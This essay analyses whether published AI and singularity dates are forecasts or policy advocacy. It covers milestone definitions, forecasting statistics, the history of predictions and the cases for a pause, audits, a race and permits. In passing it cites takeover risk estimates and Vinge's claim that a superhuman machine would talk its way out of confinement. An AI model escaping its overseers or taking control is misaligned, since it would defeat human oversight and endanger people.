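# Predicted singularity dates: forecasting or policy advocacy?

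## What is a predicted singularity date, and when is it a forecast?

The singularity is the hypothesised point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for anyone to foresee. A predicted singularity date is the year in which someone expects this to happen. People who name a year for the singularity, or for a similar event, often do so while arguing for a policy, such as a pause in AI development, a race with China, public investment, or no new rules. Critics reply that these people started with their politics and picked the year afterwards. That charge is hard to judge from the year alone, because it doesn't show which event the forecaster means or how sure of it they are.

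### Which event the year belongs to

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of what forecasters are trying to date, none of which is the singularity. (Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers directed and checked it.) Several of the eight are versions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all cognitive work at human level. Definitions of AGI differ on how much counts as "most" and which humans set the level. In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten domains of cognition, and in October 2025 they scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.

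Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, defined it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some forecasters look for a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A laboratory could have AGI for years before such effects appeared in the statistics.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), gave the term a second, official meaning in the United States. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. The new term covers everything in the old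 statutory definition, which probably includes spam filters. People in the AI industry still use it to mean something smarter than humans at every skill, according to The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, so an official who announces that super intelligence has arrived and a researcher who expects it in 2030 do not necessarily disagree.

An intelligence explosion, also called recursive self-improvement, is a rapid acceleration of AI progress because AI systems improve AI systems. It has no obvious start date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a strict definition, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and by that standard no intelligence explosion had begun by November 2026. But the article is about a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, whose researchers found that the AI company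 Anthropic had made roughly two years' worth of progress in one. They attributed most of the speed-up to AI, so on a looser definition an intelligence explosion is already under way.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, avoids some of this vagueness by dating several steps separately. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the early step is the Automated Coder, AI that fully automates coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) step comes when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI, a much higher bar than the one in OpenAI's charter.

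All this can move a date a long way. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap looks like an effect of wording. The survey is old by the standards of the field, but only the gap between the dates matters here. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus need questions that somebody can settle, so they tend to use narrower and easier tests, which probably makes their dates earlier. Their users' median was about 2033 in early 2026.

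One person can also predict two dates for different events. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. A journalist could report either date as his prediction. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it measurably affects society. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across US manufacturing, although software spreads faster than wiring. So a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists other events that people date, including the point of no return, after which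 human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the moment when everyone is dead.

Forecasters who agree on the milestone can still disagree on the year. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder even odds of arriving by mid-2028, while his colleague Eli Lifland gave it even odds by mid-2030. They used the same definition and had built their model together.

### What a single year leaves out

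A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive, and properly it is a probability distribution, a set of chances spread over the possible dates. Take an invented forecaster who has settled on one definition of AGI and holds these beliefs:

| Arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 13% | 39% |
| 2029 | 10% | 49% |
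| 2030 | 8% | 57% |
| 2031–35 | 20% | 77% |
| Later or never | 23% | |

The modal year is the most likely one, here 2027. The median year is the one by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The cumulative probability is 49% at the end of 2029, so the median falls early in 2030. The distribution has no average because it includes the possibility that AGI never arrives. The mode comes before the median because the distribution has a long tail into the future but cannot extend into the past.

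"2027" is a fair summary of these beliefs for someone betting on a single year, since the runner-up is five points behind. It will probably turn out wrong as a prediction of when AGI will arrive, because the forecaster gives an 82% chance to some other outcome, including a 74% chance that AGI arrives after 2027 or never. The five years from 2031 to 2035 together also hold more probability than 2027 does. Neither the mode, 2027, nor the median, 2030, shows the 26% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027, which an official needs to know when deciding whether to have an emergency plan ready by then. Outside this example, thezvi thinks it is a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no serious chance, but also worries that people have begun to treat it as the baseline.

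Confusing the mode with the median can make it look as if a forecaster has changed their mind when they haven't. Comparing the invented forecaster's mode of 2027 with their median of 2030 would suggest a slip of three years, though no number in the table had changed. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, their story of how superhuman AI might arrive, 2027 was their modal year, while Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers later reported that the date had slipped. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objects that the newspapers had compared the old mode with new medians. The dates had moved back, but by less than the newspapers implied, and the forecasters concede that they had not displayed their old medians very prominently.

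Many timelines are also conditional forecasts, which apply only if a stated condition is met. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026 that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose the 26% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 in the invented table also assumes that nobody slows AI down, and the forecaster sees a 40% chance of a slowdown strict enough to rule out AGI before 2028. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 26%, or about 16%. A reader who overlooks the condition would mistake 26% for the forecaster's overall estimate.

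### Statements with a year in them that are not forecasts

A forecast needs a milestone that outsiders can recognise when it comes, a period and a probability. Lifland and colleagues gave one when they put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35–65%, varying by author. No single outcome can prove a 50% forecast right or wrong, but a long run of outcomes can show whether the forecaster's probabilities are reliable. thezvi put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Since he uses their milestone and year, he disagrees with them about how likely it is, not about what the term means.

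A scenario is one detailed course of events. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional company month by month, and people disagree about its purpose. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is useful to work through events in detail even when the particular version is unlikely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. A scenario can therefore be wrong in most of its details even if the forecast behind it is reasonably accurate.

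A company target states an intention. OpenAI wants to have an AI researcher by March 2028 and, The Indian Express reports, says it is making strong progress towards it. Managers may think a target has a one-in-three chance of being met and still consider it a good target because it makes people work faster. Listing March 2028 in a table of expert forecasts assumes that OpenAI's managers expect to succeed on time, but they can set a target without expecting that.

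A warning can be reasonable even if the probability is low. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, said in November 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" of a world in which, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls an overthrow by the following May an outlier even among people who worry about such things. The phrase "a reasonable chance" doesn't specify a probability, so it is unclear how much six months without either event would count against him. It would hardly count if he meant 5%, but would count a good deal if he meant 60%.

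Advocacy is communication meant to bring about a particular decision, whether or not its factual claims are sincere. Lifland and colleagues advocate in the same post as their forecast, writing that if SAR is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent to pause or substantially 'pace ...".

### What "political" can mean

Someone who calls a date political may mean that the author chose the year, or chose to publish it, to influence policy, and would have given another year had the politics been different. Only evidence about the person can support this claim, such as a private estimate that differs from the public one or a date that moves whenever that would help a campaign. Showing that the date was wrong doesn't support it, since honest people are wrong all the time. Showing that the author stood to gain isn't enough either. In remarks that The Week relays, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos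 said that AI developers have every interest in calling their products "super" and that the word is "just marketing". He is surely right about the interest, but a company can profit from a claim and believe it too. Critics of METR make a related point when they note, as Mother Jones reports, that it depends on Anthropic's cooperation for any access to the company. That is a good reason to want someone else to check the findings, but it is weak evidence of what METR's researchers think.

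A different complaint is that the content is slanted, meaning that its errors lean one way. Showing this takes evidence about the forecast, such as its assumptions, the data it omits and how it compares with what later happened, but not about anyone's character. Naam separates the two in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calls the influential charts badly misleading, because the real tasks that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the charts suggest, but he calls the people who drew them honest and often right in the past. His evidence is incomplete, since he had little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the doubling, but it is the right kind of evidence for his claim. A slant can arise without bad faith, for instance if the people who take up forecasting AGI are the ones who expect it soon. Lifland says he discounted the views of people in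 AI safety until about 2021 for roughly that reason.

The third complaint is about how other people use the date. A legislator who supports a bill by quoting "2027" from the invented table and leaving out the 74% has used the forecast politically, even if the forecaster has never heard of the bill. The evidence for this complaint is in speeches, bills and headlines, and even overwhelming evidence of this kind shows nothing about the author's sincerity or the quality of the numbers. Authors do have some control over how easily their dates are misused. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but the scenario's own title names only one year. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would come.

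None of these charges follows merely from a forecaster wanting something. An engineer who reports that a dam will probably fail within two years unless the owners repair it is making a forecast. If she sends the report to the owners so that they will repair it, she is also advocating. Whether her forecast is right doesn't depend on what she wants. Similarly, Lifland and colleagues predict SAR for 2027 if nobody slows AI down, and they also ask everyone to slow it down.

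Such cases are hard to judge from outside because the belief can lead to the policy or result from it. A person who comes to think that SAR is a year away, and that no company can control it, will ask for a pause. Someone who already wanted a pause will welcome evidence that SAR is a year away and may not examine it closely. Both publish an early date together with a demand for a pause. Waiting may not separate them either, because if governments did impose the pause, the forecast's condition would not be met and nobody would find out whether 2027 had been right.

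## What were such dates used for before ChatGPT?

People were predicting the year thinking machines would arrive long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of those years have passed, and several of the forecasters also wrote down what they wanted done, so readers can compare their dates with their aims.

### Simon and Good

The most famous early date comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, who wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work that a man can do. Writers often cite the line from Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), but it dates from a 1960 essay. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many old predictions for Open Philanthropy, found that Simon was arguing something close to the opposite of mass unemployment, which the line seems to predict when quoted out of context.

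Simon distinguished what machines could do from what it would be profitable to have them do, which he expected to depend on comparative advantage. For example, a machine might keep accounts a hundred times as fast as a person but operate an earth-mover only twice as fast. Its owner would leave the earth-mover to the person, because an hour of the machine's time is worth far more on the accounts. Simon thought people would keep the work that involved rough ground, face-to-face service and some kinds of loosely defined problem. The economist Langlois (2002) judged in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that the essay's predictions about jobs had held up remarkably well. Simon used the twenty-year date as a premise in his argument that work would change but people would still have it. The date was badly wrong, even though the rest of the essay was sensible.

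Simon made even rasher claims in 1957, in a lecture he wrote with his colleague Allen Newell. He said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. (No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997.) The lecture appeared in the journal *Operations Research* under a title that presents heuristic problem solving, the use of rules of thumb in programs, as that field's next advance (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). So Simon was recruiting people to this approach, but he probably believed his prediction too, since someone who only wanted to impress would be unwise to set a ten-year deadline that anyone could check.

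The mathematician I. J. Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon. His article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated to 1965) began, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could set off what Good named an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. Good thought such a machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, so his median date was before 2001.

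Good's predicted dates, which Muehlhauser collected, look more like revised estimates than years chosen to hurry the builders. Critics are suspicious of him because he wanted early construction and gave an early date, but he kept moving that date later. In 1959 he guessed that construction would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if it happened within a century at all. In 1962 he predicted 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he was predicting 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 prediction.

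One notorious date may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and his denial is fairly easy to believe because the article's author also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, did more than anyone to attach the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". Because a critic had accused AI enthusiasts of saying this for the previous thirty years, he gave specific dates: "I'll be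 surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The two statements don't quite match, because the thirty years ended in 2023 but the 2005–2030 window is still open in late 2026.

Vinge's window covers AI, but he would also have counted computer networks that "wake up", people closely joined to computers, or biologically improved brains. He based his prediction mostly on the steady improvement of hardware, and he allowed that the singularity might never happen. He wrote that if single neurons compute much more than most people supposed, the computers of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain.

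He argued that laws could not stop the singularity. Even if every government were terrified of it, each advance in automation brought such a large economic and military advantage that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Nor did he expect anyone to keep a superhuman machine confined, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards would talk its way out. He thought people could still set the starting conditions. He urged more research on "intelligence amplification", tools that make people cleverer, and suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. He added that he was not asking for less money for AI research. His case against bans does not depend on the 2030 date and would be just as strong or weak if the singularity were due in 2150, though fewer engineers would have paid attention.

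*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil as predicting that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. He expects the singularity, which he describes as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence, in the mid-2040s, usually quoted as 2045. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his reasoning. Any one technology grows quickly and then levels off, in an S-curve, but Kurzweil holds that each gives way to another with a steeper curve, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. He extends this pattern back to the Big Bang and calls the singularity our "destiny".

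Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, objected that anything subject to competition eventually levels off. Modis's curves also went wrong. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at about 72%, but it is now around 92% in the United States. Much of the disagreement between the two men came from their choice of curve. Forecasters often can't tell from the data available at the time whether to draw an S-curve or an exponential, because the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential.

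### Promises, disappointments and public money

Governments spent large sums on AI in the 1980s because of promises with deadlines, though these rarely involved a singularity. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies and officials responded with the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium meant to keep the country competitive. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, whose planned products included a self-driving land vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. Britain restored AI funding it had cut in the 1970s.

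Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. A literature search found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. A rival's ten-year plan was enough to persuade funders to spend more, so nobody needed to claim that machines would soon overtake people. At a 1984 panel, senior AI researchers who stood to gain from the money warned of an "AI winter" if expectations ran too high.

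In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and its chairman asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. The AI pioneer McCarthy noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the purpose was to help the council decide whom to fund, and that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. Lighthill spent two months on his report. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), which the council published in 1973, he found respectable progress in advanced automation and in computer models of the nervous system, though less than researchers had hoped for. He was harsher about the work meant to connect the two, which he called "building robots". He wrote that no part of the field had produced the major impact that its members once promised.

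Lighthill also noticed that the boldest public predictions had gone further than most researchers' own expectations, and that their failure embarrassed the rest, so a few people's dates counted against the whole field's funding. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities, and a history that Muehlhauser quotes calls the report the basis for that decision. Similarly, the US government had cancelled all its funding for machine translation after an advisory committee found in 1966 that there was no prospect of useful translation of general scientific text. Historians disagree about how severe this first AI winter was, and Nils Nilsson, an early AI scientist, remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years. In Britain, though, the link between the sceptical report and the cuts is unusually direct.

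### Counting the predictions

Anyone can pick cases like these to suit a thesis. Armstrong and Sotala instead tried to count predictions. Singularity Institute researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 included a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year for human-level AI. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which an author gave a 50% chance. For a group of experts he took the median answer, so a whole survey carried the same weight as one journalist's guess. If an author dated only superintelligence, or something short of human level, Armstrong kept that date unchanged, so the collection mixes events that ought to have different dates.

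The predictions varied widely. Many were fifty years apart, and seven were for dates after 2100. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years ahead, according to the paper's abstract, although the counts are for 16 to 25. Of the 62 predictions that the paper labels expert, 21 (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The predictions did cluster there, but only 34 of the 95 (36%) fit the old joke that AI is always twenty years away.

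One explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make the forecaster's work matter and too far off to be proved wrong during their career. If so, the motive was more professional than political. But someone with only a vague feeling of "not soon, but probably in my time" might say twenty years too. Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern as the others, and suspected that newer forecasters were repeating old mistakes. But 15 is a small sample, and people who said "twenty years" in 1965 and in 2010 could have had very different evidence.

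The finding that people quoted most was that experts and non-experts gave almost identical answers. It rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. It did have a column for how each person had reached the prediction, and exactly 62 rows there said "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts. Kurzweil, Good and three other people appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong recounted by occupation:

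| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The data are sparse, and the window is wider than in 2012, so the percentages can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Still, people working on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected AGI soon.

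The paper's other test, of the "Maes–Garreau law", has held up better. The law is the claim that people predict the singularity for just before their own deaths, in time for it to save them. The *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly named it in 2007 after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years either side of the expected death. Some of those 12 would have fallen there by chance, since a sixty-year-old who says "twenty years" is in the window whatever they feel about dying. The low share is good evidence against the strict version of the law, but the test would miss someone who hopes to be rescued with decades to spare.

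All these results depend on whose predictions the searchers found. Of the 65 individual forecasts Muehlhauser looked at in a later version of the collection, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people whom one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Many of the futurists talked to one another on the same mailing lists, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

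### Inevitability as a political claim

Vinge's argument against bans can persuade only people who think the singularity is coming whatever they do. Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, treat that belief as a political force in its own right. They trace it to the historian Henry Adams, who concluded in 1909 from the doubling of coal output that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. By 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was calling the AI future "unstoppable".

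If a government believes AGI is inevitable, the only question left is who will build it first. It joins the race and its rivals speed up in response, so the belief itself helps bring AGI closer. A legislator who shares the belief has little reason to regulate, while one who thinks AGI might not arrive can still ask whether to build it, and on what terms. Talk of inevitability therefore favours racing over restraint, even when the speaker doesn't intend it to. Vinge probably didn't, since he found the post-human future frightening.

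The argument concerns what a belief does to the people who hold it, not whether the belief is true. Physicists who feared a German atomic bomb helped to bring about an American one, and they were right that a bomb was possible. The argument is also directed at claims of certainty. Good's "more probable than not" leaves a substantial chance of a century without ultraintelligent machines, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2009 that superintelligence might prove infeasible. Fisher and Severini distinguish such probabilistic claims from claims of certainty, and say that discrediting either is not their main aim. Their argument doesn't show that any particular date is slanted.

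### From prophets to surveys

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts. As early as 1972, the year Lighthill wrote his report, 67 British and American computer scientists answered a survey about when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The people who became famous for their predictions were much more optimistic than their colleagues. But nobody seems to have asked the 67 how sure they were, and Muehlhauser knows of no other such survey until 2005.

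Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller asked each expert for the years by which human-level machine intelligence had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of arriving. This gives a rough distribution instead of a single year, but it doesn't correct for who answers. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's own creators ran, and that the response rate in the more recent survey was 31%. They suspect that the respondents shared the singularity enthusiasts' assumptions, and that the survey made those assumptions look scientific. Their suspicion is reasonable, but nobody knows what the other 69% would have said.

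## Which policies do early and late dates support?

A government that accepts a survey's median year still has to decide what to do about it, and a date recommends nothing on its own. People who argue from a date to a policy usually need four premises, though they seldom spell them all out:

1. The event may come by year X.
2. The policy takes time to prepare, so a government that waits for certainty will act too late.
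3. The harm, or the loss of an advantage, would be hard to reverse.
4. The proposed measure would help by more than it costs.

AI forecasters can help estimate the date of a singularity, but they don't necessarily know more than other people about how long a law takes to pass, how bad it would be if China built AGI first, or whether a pause would hold.

An earlier date makes a disaster more likely to happen while a measure is in force, which can change whether the measure is worth having. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would do 100 units of damage and a measure that costs 1 unit would prevent a tenth of it. If the chance of disaster while the measure is in force is 26%, the measure saves 2.6 units on average and is worth having. If the chance is 8%, it saves only 0.8, so it is not. But if the measure would make the damage a tenth worse, as opponents of a pause or of a race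 often believe, it is a bad idea at either probability, and an earlier date makes it worse. People who agree on the date can therefore want opposite policies because they disagree about the effects. They can also have different priorities. Sarma and colleagues give the example of an official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently.

### A pause

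Christiano's case for a pause starts from a very early date. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he put the chance of superintelligence existing within a year at about one in three "if we do not slow". He put the risk of AI taking over during that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. In lectures earlier that month, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he called the risk of a takeover within three years high and compared the odds on the fastest route to a coin flip. These numbers are roughly consistent, since half of one third is about 17%. But he also said he knew of no model or set of comparable cases that could produce such a number, so any figure is an opinion. He spoke of material risk within six to 12 months in one lecture and within six to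 18 months in the next, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

His dates had recently moved forward because AI systems had done so well at research in mathematics and computer science, and because METR had found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, as thezvi (2026) recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

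Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence by November 2027 at one in three if there is no slowdown, so he thinks it will probably not exist by then. Asking an industry to stop on those odds requires further argument, and much of Christiano's argument is about theft. If a company builds a dangerous model and decides to hold it back, its security is too weak to keep out a determined foreign government, so there is a good chance that somebody steals the model or the methods for making it. The company would then have a rival with the same model and could no longer wait. On this view, nobody can count on being able to stop later, and a company needs time to fix its security. Christiano therefore wants the laboratories to stop making algorithmic progress until they can protect their research secrets and their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

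Summaries differ on how long such a pause would last. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes a pause on certain kinds of algorithmic work until security has substantially improved. thezvi says it would last until both security and alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, are ready. Companies know a good deal about how to improve security, but nobody knows how long alignment will take, and Christiano himself thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence. A legislator could reasonably support a pause until security improves but balk at one that also waits for alignment.

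Some people accept the early date and see no danger. In Shapira's debate *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan expects recursive self-improvement within a year, but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that no single system can take control of the future because many companies and AI systems compete, and somebody has to pay for every data centre. That is a serious reason to expect less danger, but it can't justify a probability of zero, particularly from someone who gives a 5% chance that people will have discarded every human body for silicon by 2050.

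Holden Karnofsky also thought the world was far from ready for dangerous models, but he had doubts about a pause. *We're Not Ready* warns that a campaign for one might win only a partial pause. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. Or governments might ban large training runs but let companies keep improving algorithms and stockpiling hardware to use when the ban ended. Christiano's proposal covers algorithms, which addresses part of this objection, but a pause in American laboratories wouldn't bind Chinese ones. thezvi thinks that people worry far too much about rivals catching up by ordinary means and that theft is the bigger problem.

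### Audits

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, used a date only slightly later than Christiano's to ask for much less. Its *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) appeared on 3 April, the same day as *AI 2027*. The group told policymakers that the scenario showed a significant potential for catastrophe "in just two years", and promoted its own proposals, chiefly national security audits of the most advanced AI systems. It had already sent these to the Trump administration, so it didn't derive them from the scenario but used the scenario as a new reason to raise them.

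That is not improper, and the group did mention that the scenario's writers were uncertain. It also wrote that the United States must address the risks today whether superintelligence comes "in one year or ten", because AI systems already give people detailed instructions for making chemical weapons. If so, the case for audits would hold even if superintelligence came late, and the 2027 date mostly serves to get busy people to read on. Audits are a small burden compared with a pause, and they can turn up problems that have nothing to do with superintelligence. It is less clear whether they work, since auditors must be able to recognise a dangerous system and somebody must have the power to act on what they find.

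### A race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also chose 2027 but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Christiano's. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He extrapolated the growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency since GPT-2, and expected automated researchers to develop superintelligence soon after AGI. He most feared that the Chinese government would reach superintelligence first and gain a decisive military advantage. He expected the US government to be running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and wanted the companies to secure their secrets well before then.

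His best argument is that a lead gives a country time to be careful. A country two years ahead of its rival can spend six months checking that its AI is safe, while a country two months ahead can't. He and Christiano agree about the early date, the weak security and the danger of Chinese theft, but disagree about whether the United States would be safer going faster or slower.

Critics of a race mostly reject the remedy, an American crash programme. If it prompts a Chinese one, it uses up the lead that was supposed to give the United States time to be cautious. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty to make superintelligence go well. Aschenbrenner would answer that China will race anyway.

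In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for their supplies. They defined AGI but gave no year for it. The case for racing depends more on having a rival than on a date, since coming second would be bad whether the winner finished in 2027 or 2040.

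The commissioners may have got the idea from Aschenbrenner, whose essays had come out five months earlier and drew a lot of attention, but there seems to be no public evidence that they did. The recommendation doesn't credit him, and people had been comparing AI to the Manhattan Project for years, so he and the commissioners could easily have reached the idea independently.

Clark reports in *Import AI 473* that researchers at RAND have since advised the United States to spend money now to preserve its freedom of action, because nobody knows which course is best on an uncertain path to superintelligence. A crash programme instead commits to one course, so the case for it weakens as the date becomes less certain.

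### Permits and power

The argument from delay is most literal when it concerns buildings. A company that expects to need a new power line in 2028 can't wait until 2028 to apply for it. Aschenbrenner imagined a trillion-dollar computing cluster by 2030 that would use more than 20% of American electricity production, and he wanted looser environmental rules so that companies could build it at home. In *Build AI in America* (2025), Anthropic estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and asked for faster permits. (Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for a slower pace of AI development.)

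If the United States is slow to connect power, it may be harmed by becoming dependent on other countries. Companies may build their largest clusters abroad, where another government could seize them or steal from them, and a data centre is hard to move once built.

People who want a pause think an early date makes faster permits harmful, because more computing power brings the dangerous event closer. People who doubt the date object instead that the public may end up paying for power stations that nobody needs. That risk is smaller for power stations than for AI chips, because a power station can supply other customers for decades, while chips are obsolete within a few years.

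### Late dates

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If the singularity is that far away, governments can leave regulation until later. In its best form, this argument holds even if AI is dangerous. Legislators who write rules now have to guess what the machines will be like, and may burden small firms with duties that only large ones can afford. If they wait ten years, they will know much more, and if the singularity is thirty years away, they will still have time to act.

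Opponents of waiting usually reply that a forecast with a late median still gives some chance of an early arrival. Erdil expects full automation around 2040, but in the debate with Kokotajlo he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that the world needs a sensible plan in either case. Someone who sees a 20% chance of such a drastic change within three years can't easily use 2040 as a reason to do nothing.

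One person's dates can also support acting quickly on one policy and slowly on another. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. But he gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. Adding the medians gives a rough date of the mid-2040s for AI doing half of knowledge-work jobs. Given these dates, a government would want to secure the laboratories quickly but could take much longer over unemployment insurance.

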